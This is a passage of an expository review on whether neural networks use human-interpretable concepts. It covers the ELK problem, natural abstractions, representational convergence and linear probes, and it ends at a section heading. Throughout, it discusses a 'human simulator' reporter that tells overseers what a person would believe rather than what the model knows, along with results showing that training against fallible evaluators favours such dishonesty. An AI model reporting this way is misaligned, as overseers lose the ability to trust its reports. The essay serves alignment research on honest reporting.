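# Evidence that trained neural networks represent human-interpretable concepts

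## Eliciting latent knowledge and the problem of mismatched concepts

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of parameters. Training adjusts those parameters on data until the function does some task well, such as predicting the next word of a text, the folded shape of a protein or the weather a few days ahead. Nobody chooses or labels the quantities the network computes between input and output. Researchers nevertheless find that some of them track things people already have names for, such as whether a sentence is in French or which player holds a square on a game board. Anyone who wants to learn what a model has worked out about the world, and cannot judge that from its outputs, has reason to ask how common such matches are and how much of a network they account for.

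In AI safety research, the issue is closely tied to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report what it knows, even when people cannot check the answer. The Alignment Research Center announced the work in *ARC's first technical report*, which described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. An ontology is the set of concepts in which a person or a model describes the world. If the two ontologies match, the mapping may be short and easy to find. The worry is that a very capable model may have concepts so unlike ours that the mapping takes a lot of computation, or that there is no fact about which mapping is right.

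### The SmartVault and its two reporters

Christiano and colleagues imagine a building, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. It has so many sensors and actuators that an AI has to operate it. The AI's core is a predictor, a network that uses the camera feed and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. A search procedure tries many action sequences and executes one whose predicted footage people would rate highly.

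Some sequences keep the diamond on its pedestal. Others swap it for a fake or feed the camera a false picture, and the predicted footage looks just as good. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must have taken the tampering into account somewhere in its computation, so it contains information that the people judging the footage lack.

The proposed remedy is a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can reliably answer these questions only for easy scenes, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They train the reporter on those scenes and hope it also answers honestly on the hard ones.

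Christiano and colleagues show how this could fail by supposing that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a graph whose nodes are facts and whose arrows show how the probability of one fact depends on others. Two different reporters then fit the easy scenes perfectly.

The direct translator converts the predictor's nodes into the human's. Suppose the predictor has a node for every point in space, recording what is there, while the person has a single node for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The translator searches the predictor's nodes for the diamond and sets the person's node to match. The human simulator takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor, and infers what a person would conclude from them. If a thief leaves a perfect fake, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator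 reports that it is still there. The two always agree in training, so they have the same loss, the error score that training tries to reduce. If the people labelling scenes make errors, the simulator has a lower loss because it reproduces those errors.

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* gives a more useful description of the human simulator than "flatterer": it is one example of a reporter that does its own reasoning instead of using the predictor's knowledge, so its competence does not extend to questions harder than those it was trained on. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies this distinction to language models and proposes training a model under many levels of oversight quality to elicit the answer it would give an ideal evaluator.

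### From better labels to mismatched concepts

The ELK report proceeds as a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker describes a possible situation where that strategy produces a bad reporter. If the breaker finds even one coherent counterexample, the builder must start over.

Suppose the builder has a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the scene using what they know about their own actions. If the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a human could think of, the operator might exploit one while an observer checks three others. A reporter that imitates the observer would then get the label wrong. The breaker responds with a reporter that reasons as thoroughly as it can within the human model and checks all hundred. This reporter fits the labels but still misses an attack that relies on physics no human understands.

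The builder can then use AI assistants to extend human understanding. The breaker replies that gradient descent, which tunes a network's parameters, may acquire some kinds of knowledge far more efficiently than anything resembling science does. Christiano and colleagues compare a future, stronger version of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, with a model that can break down and explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The explaining model could easily cost much more to train.

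As a last resort, the builder lets people change their own world model in whatever way would best predict the footage. The best-predicting model may have no node for "diamond" or "robber". With this ontology mismatch, a person given the model could label only the footage itself. Christiano and colleagues use the term "ontology identification" for the subproblem of finding the right correspondence between the two models. They were unsure whether it made up 50 per cent or 5 per cent of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

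### Why the wrong reporter can be the cheaper one

If labels cannot separate the two reporters, training might still favour one of them for its structure. The obvious candidate is a penalty on complexity. Training would then minimise

loss + λ × complexity,

where λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. With error-free labels both reporters have the same loss, so the simpler one wins.

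The direct translator could end up more complex than the human simulator, even though it seems simpler at first. The translator needs only a definition of each human concept in terms of the predictor's internals, while the simulator needs an entire model of how a person understands the world, including all the relations among concepts. But that model doesn't have to grow with the predictor, whereas the translator's definitions can get longer as the predictor's terms move further from ours, with no obvious upper limit.

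Some invented numbers illustrate the crossover. Suppose the human model takes 1,000 units to write down, the procedure for reasoning with it takes 100, and the instructions for finding the footage in the predictor take 20. The simulator then takes 1,120 units in total. Suppose also that there are 50 human concepts, and that the translator needs some number of units to define each one.

| Units to define one concept | Translator for all 50 concepts | Translator for one concept | Human simulator |
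| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 200 | 4 | 1,120 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20 | 1,120 |
| 60 | 3,000 | 60 | 1,120 |
| 1,500 | 75,000 | 1,500 | 1,120 |

The penalty selects the translator up to about 22 units per concept and the simulator beyond that, where a stronger penalty makes things worse. Training a separate reporter for a single question helps a good deal, because the simulator still needs the whole human model to answer even one question well. In the last row, however, the penalty selects the simulator even with a separate reporter.

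This can happen even if the translator is small compared with the predictor. If the translator were always a thousandth of the predictor's size, it would pass 1,120 units once the predictor passed 1.12 million. Concepts that are easy to extract relative to the size of the network could therefore still be harder to define than a person is to model, and that second comparison is the one that matters.

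Penalising computation time instead of complexity looks somewhat better. The simulator has to reason through the human model for every question, whereas the translator can reuse reasoning that the predictor has already done. But if the predictor has 10 trillion nodes, the translator might have to look at so many of them that even quick look-ups take a long time in total. Christiano and colleagues saw much more hope in this approach than in the complexity penalty, and they could not rule out that a cleverly designed dataset could make the honest policy faster.

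"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising reporters that rely on late stages of the predictor's computation, because the predictor computes the footage last. The counterexample is a thief who first rigs the camera to always show the diamond, then later decides whether to steal it. The human's belief is then determined before the diamond's fate, so the penalty can favour a reporter that gives the human's belief instead of the truth.

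The Alignment Research Center invited outside proposals in 2022, received 197 and paid out $274,000 in prizes. Several entrants wanted to expose a human simulator by testing whether the reporter's machinery also helps with other tasks that involve predicting people. In *ELK prize results*, the centre replied that training could produce a scrambled simulator that does badly on those tasks. Unscrambling it could be harder than learning to predict people from scratch, so the test would not reveal which kind of reporter one had.

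### Three ways for concepts to differ

All of this depends on translation being difficult. Christiano and colleagues describe three kinds of mismatch that could make it so, and they take some more seriously than others.

In the standard example of mismatched concepts, the predictor represents the world in terms of lower-level physics. People might think in terms of solid objects and fluids while the model uses atoms, or people might use the standard model of particle physics while the model uses vibrating strings. To answer how many people are in a room, the translator must work up from fields to atoms to molecules to bodies. Christiano and colleagues find this a useful mental picture, but write that "we don't think it's very likely". They add that if it did occur, ordinary science would be unusually well suited to it, because scientists could trace how the new structures give rise to the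 old ones. The right translation would also probably be fairly easy to pick out, and the example could not be scaled up indefinitely, because the physical world has only finite complexity.

A predictor might instead use higher-level abstractions that people lack. It could forecast the long-run course of a society from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread, without referring to what individual people believe or want. Such a model would still be good at predicting what individuals say. A human simulator needs this skill, so the risk of getting one is high even though a translation exists.

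"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" focuses by far the most on a mismatch it calls "messy", in which the predictor's structure is neither higher-level nor lower-level than ours and a person might not recognise its parts as abstractions at all. The predictor might use heuristics about how to think that are tangled up with beliefs about the world, or it might reason directly over a mass of correlations that captures real regularities but has no hierarchy. The paper cites the large language models of 2021 as evidence, because researchers could recognise some of their structures but a great deal remained opaque. It does not claim to know that models are like this, and it also treats as plausible the optimistic story, in which models mostly use familiar concepts that we have yet to locate. One version of that story is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many kinds of learner settle on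 the same high-level concepts, including those people use.

These mismatches would produce different experimental results. If the network's concepts are lower-level than ours, a human concept should be recoverable, but only by combining a great many parts of the network. If they are higher-level, the human concept might be absent, or present only in the part of the network that predicts human speech. A messy mismatch is the hardest to detect, because researchers could find hundreds of familiar concepts in a network even if the rest of what it represents doesn't match human concepts.

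### Honest answers with and without shared concepts

A reporter can also be dishonest for reasons other than mismatched concepts. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, restate ELK with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of cause and effect whose nodes represent facts about the environment, an agent's decisions, and the utility that training rewards. In their example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects those measurements, but the developers have no record of it, so the reward cannot depend on it directly. They define an answer as truthful if it matches the variable's actual value, and as honest if it matches the value that is most probable under the agent's own model, given what the agent observes.

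They then prove two results about agents that are "robustly capable", meaning their behaviour stays optimal under any shift in the environment. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every such agent ends up simulating the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training strategy that doesn't favour some robustly capable agents over others may still produce one that simulates the evaluator.

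Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers share the same variables, which sets ontology mismatch aside. Their impossibility result therefore implies that a model with perfectly human concepts can still give dishonest reports. But the result covers strategies that rely on feedback about behaviour. A developer who can also read a network's internal state has another basis for choosing between agents, and so need not be indifferent between them. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from interpretability methods as one option. Readable concepts would not solve ELK, but they might supply information that behaviour alone cannot.

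Without shared variables, even the goal is hard to state. Friedl and colleagues ask what an honest answer would be if the question maps to nothing in the agent's model. Christiano and colleagues concede that they have no precise account of what the translating functions should do or why they should exist. They therefore restrict ELK to plain cases. For example, a model that represents the world as constantly changing fields might be asked whether this is the chair someone sat on a minute ago. It should say yes, because "same chair" is how a person explains why the chair looks the same, but its answer should change if someone has secretly substituted a replica. A harder case is an overseer who thinks miasma causes flu and questions a model that represents viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, "miasma was present" is roughly the right translation, but it is wrong if a poisoner worked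 from the guest list. The boundary is fuzzy, and Christiano and colleagues would not count a failure there as a serious counterexample.

A 2026 post, *can elk be brute forced intertheoretic reduction*, makes a stronger claim. It argues that there should be one canonical way to reduce one model of physics to another, since several equally good reductions would mean that human physics is not grounded in anything. The Alignment Research Center's own later approach, in *Finding gliders in the game of life*, also looks for a principled link. Its example is a grid world in which cells switch on and off by simple rules and some patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid. The nter proposes locating the glider inside a model by searching for the *reason* certain outputs of the model are correlated. Both proposals are easiest to believe for physics, where Christiano and colleagues thought a mismatch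 unlikely. The centre expects its ideas to carry over to messier systems, but the glider example does not test that.

### What evidence about present networks can do

In the builder–breaker game, a strategy fails if there is any plausible predictor for which it doesn't work, even an unlikely one. Christiano and colleagues chose this standard because a method that works on human-level AI may stop working soon afterwards, leaving no time to find another. It also lets them test a strategy quickly on paper, without building it. Christiano gave about a 50 per cent chance that ELK has a worst-case solution.

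No experiment on an existing network can win that game for the builder. Finding a readable "diamond" in a thousand networks does not show that the next one will have it, and the networks of most concern are larger and more capable than any whose internals researchers have studied. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the messiness of real systems might postpone a failure. In their caricature, a method that fails at a billion parameters in their simplified model might keep working up to a trillion in practice. Success up to some size is therefore as consistent with a later failure as it is with there being no problem.

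Experiments can provide evidence about how *likely* the counterexample is. Many people who expect alignment to go well in practice are, in effect, betting that this kind of mismatch will never really come up.

The less likely a finding would be if the pessimists were right, the more it should change anyone's mind. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone assigns a 50 per cent probability to messy mismatch in advanced models. If readable concepts would turn up in a network trained on human text with probability 0.90 given messy mismatch and 0.95 without it, finding them lowers that probability to about 49 per cent. If the corresponding figures for a network trained on protein sequences were 0.3 and 0.8, finding them there would lower it from 50 to about 27 per cent.

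### Looking inside a network

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, and each entry in the list is a neuron. The list for a given input is the layer's activation, which one can picture as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

The simplest hope is that a single neuron stands for a single concept. Christiano and colleagues grant that people could then just look at the "diamond" neuron, although they would have to check that it was not a "human thinks there is a diamond" neuron. The translator would be tiny, because pointing to one neuron among a million takes about 20 bits, and one among a billion about 30.

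More often, researchers look for a concept direction, a vector along which activations move as the concept becomes more present. Specifying one takes a coefficient for every neuron in the layer, which makes the description longer but still modest. To find such a direction, researchers can train a linear probe, which is a linear classifier or regression, on labelled examples. A learned dictionary is built without labels. A second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large stock. Researchers call these directions features and name each one afterwards by looking at the inputs on which it is active.

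Each of these tools assumes that the translation from a model's concepts to human ones is simple. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) posits a linear "ontology translation" from the strengths of a model's features to the strengths of human ones. Under that assumption, a varied enough set of situations that people understand correctly can remove the ambiguity about the rest, much as enough independent points determine a linear function. The hard cases for ELK are those where no such map exists and familiar concepts are a very complicated function of the internals. An evaluator may then be unable to tell whether a translation reads the concept from the internals or constructs it itself.

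Whatever method produced a finding, five questions decide how much it counts against the worry about mismatch.

1. Is the concept present? A flexible enough probe can compute a property that the network itself never computed, so a high score needs a control, such as the same probe on an untrained network.

2. Does the model use it? Christiano and colleagues' informal criteria for knowledge ask for a feature of the computation that tracks the fact in question and, by tracking it, helps the model achieve a lower loss. Correlation covers only half of that. The other half calls for intervention: steering, which adds a vector to the activations to see whether behaviour changes as predicted, or ablation, which removes something to see what the model can no longer do.

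3. How much of the model's activity do such concepts cover? A list of readable features, however long, leaves messy mismatch open if most of the computation lies outside it.

4. Does it arise without human-made data? A model of human text could have copied its concepts from the people who wrote the text. A network that learned from proteins, weather records or its own games had far less opportunity to do so.

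5. Can it be found without labels that people cannot supply? Researchers usually locate a concept with examples whose answers they already know. In the SmartVault the answers that matter are the ones nobody knows, and a direction fitted to easy scenes may track the diamond or only what a person watching the camera would believe about it.

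## Theoretical reasons to expect shared or different concepts

Whether advanced models will use concepts like ours depends partly on the world they learn from. If physical systems lend themselves to certain summaries, any good learner may end up with roughly those summaries, and people may have done so already. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed this argument in the most detail. In a 2021 post, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth split the hypothesis into three claims:

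1. Abstractability: for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits in a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself.
2. Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
3. Convergence: many kinds of learner acquire and use approximately the same summaries.

The third claim could hold without the second. Models would then agree with one another and still be hard for people to read.

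### Information that survives at a distance

A gas can be modelled as perfectly elastic balls bouncing around in a sealed box. A full description gives the position and velocity of every ball, which takes six numbers per ball. A litre of gas at room temperature and ordinary pressure holds about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, so describing it fully takes about 1.5 × 10²³ numbers. Collisions magnify any small error in an observer's knowledge of the motions, so the observer soon has no idea where any particular ball is.

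The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box are exceptions because the motion conserves them. Temperature is proportional to the energy per ball. The ideal gas law, PV = NkT, then gives the pressure P from the volume V, the number of balls N, the temperature T and a constant k. Someone who wants to know whether the box will burst can ignore everything else. Similarly, a gear contains a huge number of moving atoms, but the rest of the gearbox responds only to the gear's angle.

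The existence of good summaries doesn't explain why a network would use them. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth considers a simulation that tracks every molecule in a forest. It predicts as well as anything could and implicitly contains the trees, but there is no simple way to pick them out. So predictive power alone does not produce readable concepts. Wentworth argues that real networks use summaries such as "tree" because they can't pass that much information around, and a summary lets them predict distant things with less. The argument therefore depends on networks having limited capacity.

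Wentworth proposed testing the first two claims by simulating a realistic system in low-level detail, computing what information survives at a distance, and checking whether that information is compact and whether people recognise it. Testing the third would mean training a predictor in a simulated environment with known abstractions and looking for those abstractions inside it. The most favourable cases are in physics. The social sciences are harder because rival schools describe the same events in different terms, and the messy mismatch that Christiano and colleagues worry about seems more likely there than in a gas.

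### When one model's concepts determine another's

*Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 review of Wentworth's work, separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from a mathematical account of what those abstractions are. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) develops the mathematics more cleanly, using two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between the parts with a latent variable, a quantity in the model that nobody observes directly. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses.

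She gets one if her latent Λ meets two conditions:

- Mediation: given Λ, X₁ carries no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a natural latent. Temperature is approximately a natural latent for two well-separated chunks of gas at equilibrium. Either chunk is enough to estimate the temperature accurately, and once the temperature is known, the molecular details of one chunk provide no information about those of the other.

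The proof assumes that Bob's latent also mediates between the two parts, X₁ and X₂, so it must contain all the information they share. Alice's latent can be determined from either part alone, so it belongs to that shared information, and Bob's latent must determine it. The converse also holds. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂, so a guarantee that covers every possible Bob requires X₁ alone to determine Alice's latent. The same is true of X₂, and together these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

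Small violations of the theorem's conditions weaken its conclusion only slightly. In one worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes the median result (essentially, which side came up more often), and then repeats the process. The second batch almost always predicts the first batch's median, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

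Three limits of the theorem matter for ELK. An exact natural latent exists only if some quantity that each part determines by itself accounts for all the dependence between the parts. Alice and Bob must also agree on their predictions and on how to divide up what they observe, but a person who does not understand how a thief tampered with the SmartVault will make different predictions from the AI. Most importantly, the theorem shows that in certain cases a translation exists as a function of Bob's latent, but it does not limit how long that function takes to write down or compute.

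Wentworth has sketched how the idea might apply to the SmartVault. A tiny flaw in the diamond, visible in one video frame, helps to predict other frames. If a thief substitutes a fake without the flaw, the flaw no longer helps to predict later frames, so the fake counts as a separate object in the predictor's model. But when Wentworth wrote this, the mathematics yielded a single summary that mixed the diamond, the walls and the lighting together. An efficient predictor might also never compute what is happening behind a screen, so its model would contain no answer to find.

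Wentworth and Lorell give only an informal argument that trained systems will tend to represent natural latents. They argue that a narrow internal channel favors passing along the smallest variable that is sufficient for the task. Experimenters could test this by checking whether natural latents are easier to find inside networks than other quantities that are equally predictable.

### The things people value and human values

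In "Alignment By Default", Wentworth gave about a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction, including neural networks, would end up with a simple embedding of human values, such as a direction in activation space. He gave only about a 10 per cent chance that this would lead to an aligned AI. One reason is that further training on human feedback might teach the system to model how people give feedback instead of using the values it already represents, which is close to the human simulator problem.

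Wentworth later said the 70 per cent was for a different claim, that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and that the *inputs* to human values (the things people care about) are natural abstractions. Wentworth raised the figure for that claim to at least 85 per cent, but was less sure that human values are themselves a natural abstraction, mainly because they differ so much between cultures.

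These are one researcher's judgements, but the distinction between things people value and the values themselves is useful. The case for a shared concept is weaker for a question about values, such as "Would people approve of this plan?", than for a question about something people value, such as "Is the diamond in the vault?"

### Three pressures on large networks

Based on how networks are trained, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola (2024) similarly propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that, as models improve, their representations converge on a shared model of the reality behind the data. They name three pressures toward this convergence.

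Neural networks may learn shared concepts for three reasons. First, a representation has to serve every task the model performs, and each new task rules out some candidates. If each of ten unrelated tasks eliminated half of 1,000 candidates, about one would remain. Second, a larger network can represent more functions, so it is more likely to get close to the best one, while two small networks may learn different approximations. Third, networks tend to learn simple functions among those that fit the data, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to grow with network size.

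All three pressures shrink the set of solutions, but none ensures that the remaining solutions use human-like concepts. The training tasks come largely from people. Training a model to predict English captions for photographs strongly favors dividing up the photographs as English does, and a thousand such tasks may all rule out the same representations. The argument holds only if a single representation is best for a wide range of tasks, including tasks that people did not set.

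Huh and colleagues expect models to converge as their capacity grows, which is in some tension with Wentworth's argument because his relies on capacity being limited. Both could be right over some range of sizes. Larger networks might have room for concepts that a human brain could not hold, and Wentworth allows for this on very large hardware. The measurements of convergence covered in a later section address this question most directly if they track similarity to human concepts as well as similarity between models, and if they include networks trained on data that people did not write.

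### What identical predictions determine

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact answer to part of the convergence question for language models that predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) by comparing two vectors. The vector f(x) represents the text so far, and g(y) represents a candidate token. The model gives token y a probability proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)), so the vectors affect its predictions only through their dot product.

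Many different models can therefore make the same predictions. Suppose the text vector is (2, 1) and the token vector is (3, 4), so that the dot product is 6 + 4 = 10. A second model could have the same vectors, but with the first coordinate of every text vector multiplied by ten and the first coordinate of every token vector divided by ten. Its vectors would be (20, 1) and (0.3, 4), and the dot product would still be 10. A third model could have an extra coordinate that is zero in every token vector. Its text vectors could then have any value in that coordinate without changing the predictions.

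Marconato and colleagues prove that two models make the same predictions exactly when an invertible linear map connects the parts of their vectors that contribute to the dot product. Such a map keeps flat boundaries flat. So if a linear probe on one model's text vectors can recover its answer to "Is the text written in English?", a linear probe can do the same on any model that makes the same predictions, provided the information lies in the parts that affect predictions.

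The theorem places no constraints outside those parts, but researchers still find regularity there. For example, the whole vector from "easy" to "easiest" is often parallel to the one from "lucky" to "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues suggest that the architecture or the training algorithm may limit which models people get in practice.

The theorem requires the models to share a vocabulary and give identical probabilities for every possible text, which no two separately trained models do. Experiments would have to establish how far a probe's success carries over between models that only roughly agree. The theorem is also not specific to human concepts, since the same results apply to patterns among meaningless strings. It constrains only the final text vector, not how the earlier layers produce it.

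### Identical outputs from disordered networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the computation behind an output can vary. It uses small networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. Every hidden neuron also has a value at every pixel, so it can be displayed as an image too, and a person can inspect the whole computation.

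Kumar and colleagues studied networks evolved on Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by picking their favourites from among mutated variants. They also trained networks by gradient descent to reproduce the same pictures, including one of a skull. The outputs matched, but the internals looked radically different. In the evolved networks, parts of the computation corresponded to sensible parts or regularities of the image. The trained networks had what the researchers call a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the information behind a single concept sits in disconnected pieces, which the network uses in different contexts. It is entangled because changing one thing also changes others that should be independent. Varying individual weights was a far better way to change one underlying concept of the picture in the evolved networks than in the trained ones.

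If large models are like this, a probe used as a reporter and fitted on easy scenes might find the part of the "diamond" concept that the predictor uses in those scenes and miss the part it uses when someone has tampered with the camera. The probe would still pass every test whose answer people could check.

But a result about networks that each draw a single picture may not hold for large language models, and Kumar and colleagues call their setting a toy domain. People also shaped the tidy networks by choosing images at each generation, which may have favoured images with parts that could vary sensibly. Kumar and colleagues do not argue that gradient descent always produces disorder. They suspect that training towards one fixed objective contributes a lot to it, and a model trained on a vast range of text is under different pressures.

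*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that two representations can be equivalent on ordinary observations and still differ under intervention, which suggests a useful test. Researchers could alter a concept where the model uses it in one context and see whether the model's behaviour changes appropriately in others. If the concept is fractured, the change should not carry over.

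### Senses, goals and concepts people do not use

A learner's concepts might also be orderly but suited to a different way of life from ours. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the world as a particular kind of animal perceives it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people cannot see, but they do not see red. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) argue that a system's senses, possible actions, goals and resources shape its representations, and that two systems have similar representations to the extent that these factors overlap. For a neural network, the equivalents include its architecture, training data and objective.

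If there is one best representation, as Huh and colleagues propose, the remaining differences between good systems should look like random error. Bosch and colleagues instead expect these differences to be systematic and useful. They cite the tendency of standard image classifiers to rely on texture where people rely on overall shape. This example fits their view, but the reliance on texture could also be a fault that better training removes. Systematic differences that persist as networks improve would be stronger evidence.

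Bosch and colleagues accept that some representations may be universal, since sight, echolocation and whiskers can all reveal a solid obstacle. They also consider a model so large that it combines every Umwelt, and predict that only subspaces within it would match any individual species. That would be fairly good news for ELK, because a reporter requires the predictor to contain human concepts but can still work if it contains many others.

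Wentworth agrees that goals matter. An alien with no interest in the Earth's surface, for example, would have no concept of a tree. But Wentworth thinks the world fixes a discrete set of available abstractions, with nothing that is almost but not quite "tree", and goals only determine which of them a mind uses. The disagreement is hard to settle with human examples. Traditional Pacific navigators kept track of a voyage by imagining a third island and following its position against the stars, and some Western anthropologists mistook this island for an emergency refuge. The imagined island might be an unfamiliar abstraction from the same set, or a sign that no fixed set exists. A clearer test would be to train networks on the same data with different goals and see whether their concepts fall into a few recurring kinds or vary continuously.

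Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, argues that training networks to predict can lead them to learn non-human concepts. A network that distinguishes sweaters from shoes could use their shapes, cues such as pleats and laces, or a texture typical of sweaters that people never rely on. Training rewards accurate predictions regardless of which features the network uses. Features learned for one task often work well on another, which suggests that networks learn something general. Yet noise too faint for a person to see can make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) concluded that networks exploit reliably predictive features that humans do not use. Drawing on their work, Freiesleben speculates that such concepts probably outnumber the useful ones people have.

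The argument works only if many sets of features predict about equally well. That is plausible for a model that sorts clothes but less so for one that must do thousands of things, and Freiesleben expects image generators to be more promising places to find human concepts than image classifiers. Non-human concepts are difficult to count because a linear probe needs labelled examples and, as Freiesleben points out, people can't label examples of a concept they don't have.

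## Linear probes and concept directions in language models

A linear probe for a single concept direction needs only one coefficient for each neuron in the layer, plus a threshold. For the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion parameters, that is 8,192 coefficients. A probe this small would largely address the worry that reading a model's concepts takes too much computation, provided it detects the model's own concept and not something correlated with it.

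### How researchers find a direction

To find the direction for "this text is in French", a researcher can collect French and English sentences that are otherwise as similar as possible, run each one through the model, and record the activation h at a chosen layer and position, often the last token.

The simplest method subtracts the means:

d = (mean of h over the French sentences) − (mean of h over the English sentences).

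A new sentence gets the score (h − μ) · d / |d|, where μ is the mean of all the recorded activations. The only remaining choice is a threshold.

The alternative is to train a linear classifier. A logistic probe has a weight vector w and a number b, and estimates

P(French | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))).

Training adjusts w and b to maximize the probability of the correct labels. For a quantity such as latitude, researchers use ridge regression instead. If the rows of a matrix A are activations and Y holds the true values, the weights are W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY, where I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights.

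The two methods can give different results, for example, in a hypothetical layer with two neurons. The first neuron holds the sentence length plus 1 if the sentence is in French, or the length minus 1 if it is in English. The second neuron holds only the length.

| Sentence | English activation | French activation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Medium | (2, 3) | (4, 3) |
| Long | (4, 5) | (6, 5) |

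The means are (2, 3) and (4, 3), so d = (2, 0). Projecting onto d uses only the first neuron, which mixes language with length. With the threshold at the overall mean of 3, this projection misclassifies the short French sentence and the long English one. A probe with w = (1, −1) and b = 0 subtracts the length and makes no errors.

However, d is better for changing the language. Adding it to the short English activation (0, 1) gives (2, 1), the short French activation. Adding w gives (1, 0), which the probe also classifies as French, but this changes the length too.

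*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) explains that a probe vector and a displacement are different mathematical objects, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. If someone makes the first neuron's values ten times larger and adjusts the later weights to compensate, a displacement of (2, 0) becomes (20, 0), while a probe of (1, −1) becomes (0.1, −1). Researchers routinely measure the angle between the two or add probe weights to activations, and both practices assume a particular geometry for the activation space.

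### Reading, changing and adding

The idea behind all this is the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace its current popularity to a 2022 formulation by Elhage and colleagues, that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. They counted 612 papers that had used the phrase by December 2025. It covers at least three claims:

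- A concept can be read linearly: some w and b exist for which w · h + b gives the right answer, within a stated margin of error.
- It can be changed linearly: adding a fixed vector v to the activation makes the concept more present in what the model goes on to produce. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes the condition as P(attribute | h + αv) > P(attribute | h), with α setting the size of the push.
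- Concepts combine by addition: the activation is a constant plus a sum of concept vectors, h = c + x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + …, where each x is the strength of one concept.

The claim that a layer contains information about a concept can be true even if no later layer uses that information. Yao and colleagues therefore describe the linear representation hypothesis as a family of claims, including one in which a concept occupies a plane or a larger subspace instead of a line.

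A single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that *all* features are linear directions, but the claim that *some* are can't be refuted, because a defender can always reply that a failed case wasn't one of them. Lee and colleagues propose that anyone making the claim should specify a model, a location inside it, a definition of the feature and a dataset, and say whether they are claiming that the information is present or that the model uses it.

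A result for one definition of a concept may not hold for another. For example, one study defines gender by word pairs such as "king" and "queen", while another uses the gender a model associates with nurses. The mathematical arguments for linearity mostly concern a network's final layer, but experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

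Further training can also change a concept's direction. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, looked for a direction separating maths problems from factual questions in Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba. A single direction classified 99.75 per cent of 400 examples correctly, as good as a probe using all 1,024 dimensions. In a version of the model trained further with reinforcement learning, linear probes still separated the two groups perfectly, but the old and new directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.45, where 1 means identical. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions would usually score within a few hundredths of zero, so the old and new directions are clearly related. Still, anyone who fits a reporter and then keeps training the model will probably have to refit it.

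One problem for the additive claim is that "The chef will see the actor" and "the actor will see the chef" contain the same concepts, so a plain sum would give both sentences the same activation. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that networks add up pairs instead. Each pair multiplies a vector for a word by a vector for its role, which gives a grid of products. The first sentence is then the sum of chef ⊗ subject, see ⊗ verb and actor ⊗ object. They fitted this formula to sentences of that form in Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B, and it accounted for more than 60 per cent of the variation in the activations. For models built to produce sentence embeddings, the figure was over 90 per cent. This is good support for the addition of word-role pairs, though every sentence followed one template, with 77 occupations and five verbs,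 and Zhang and McCoy chose the roles themselves.

### From word analogies to maps

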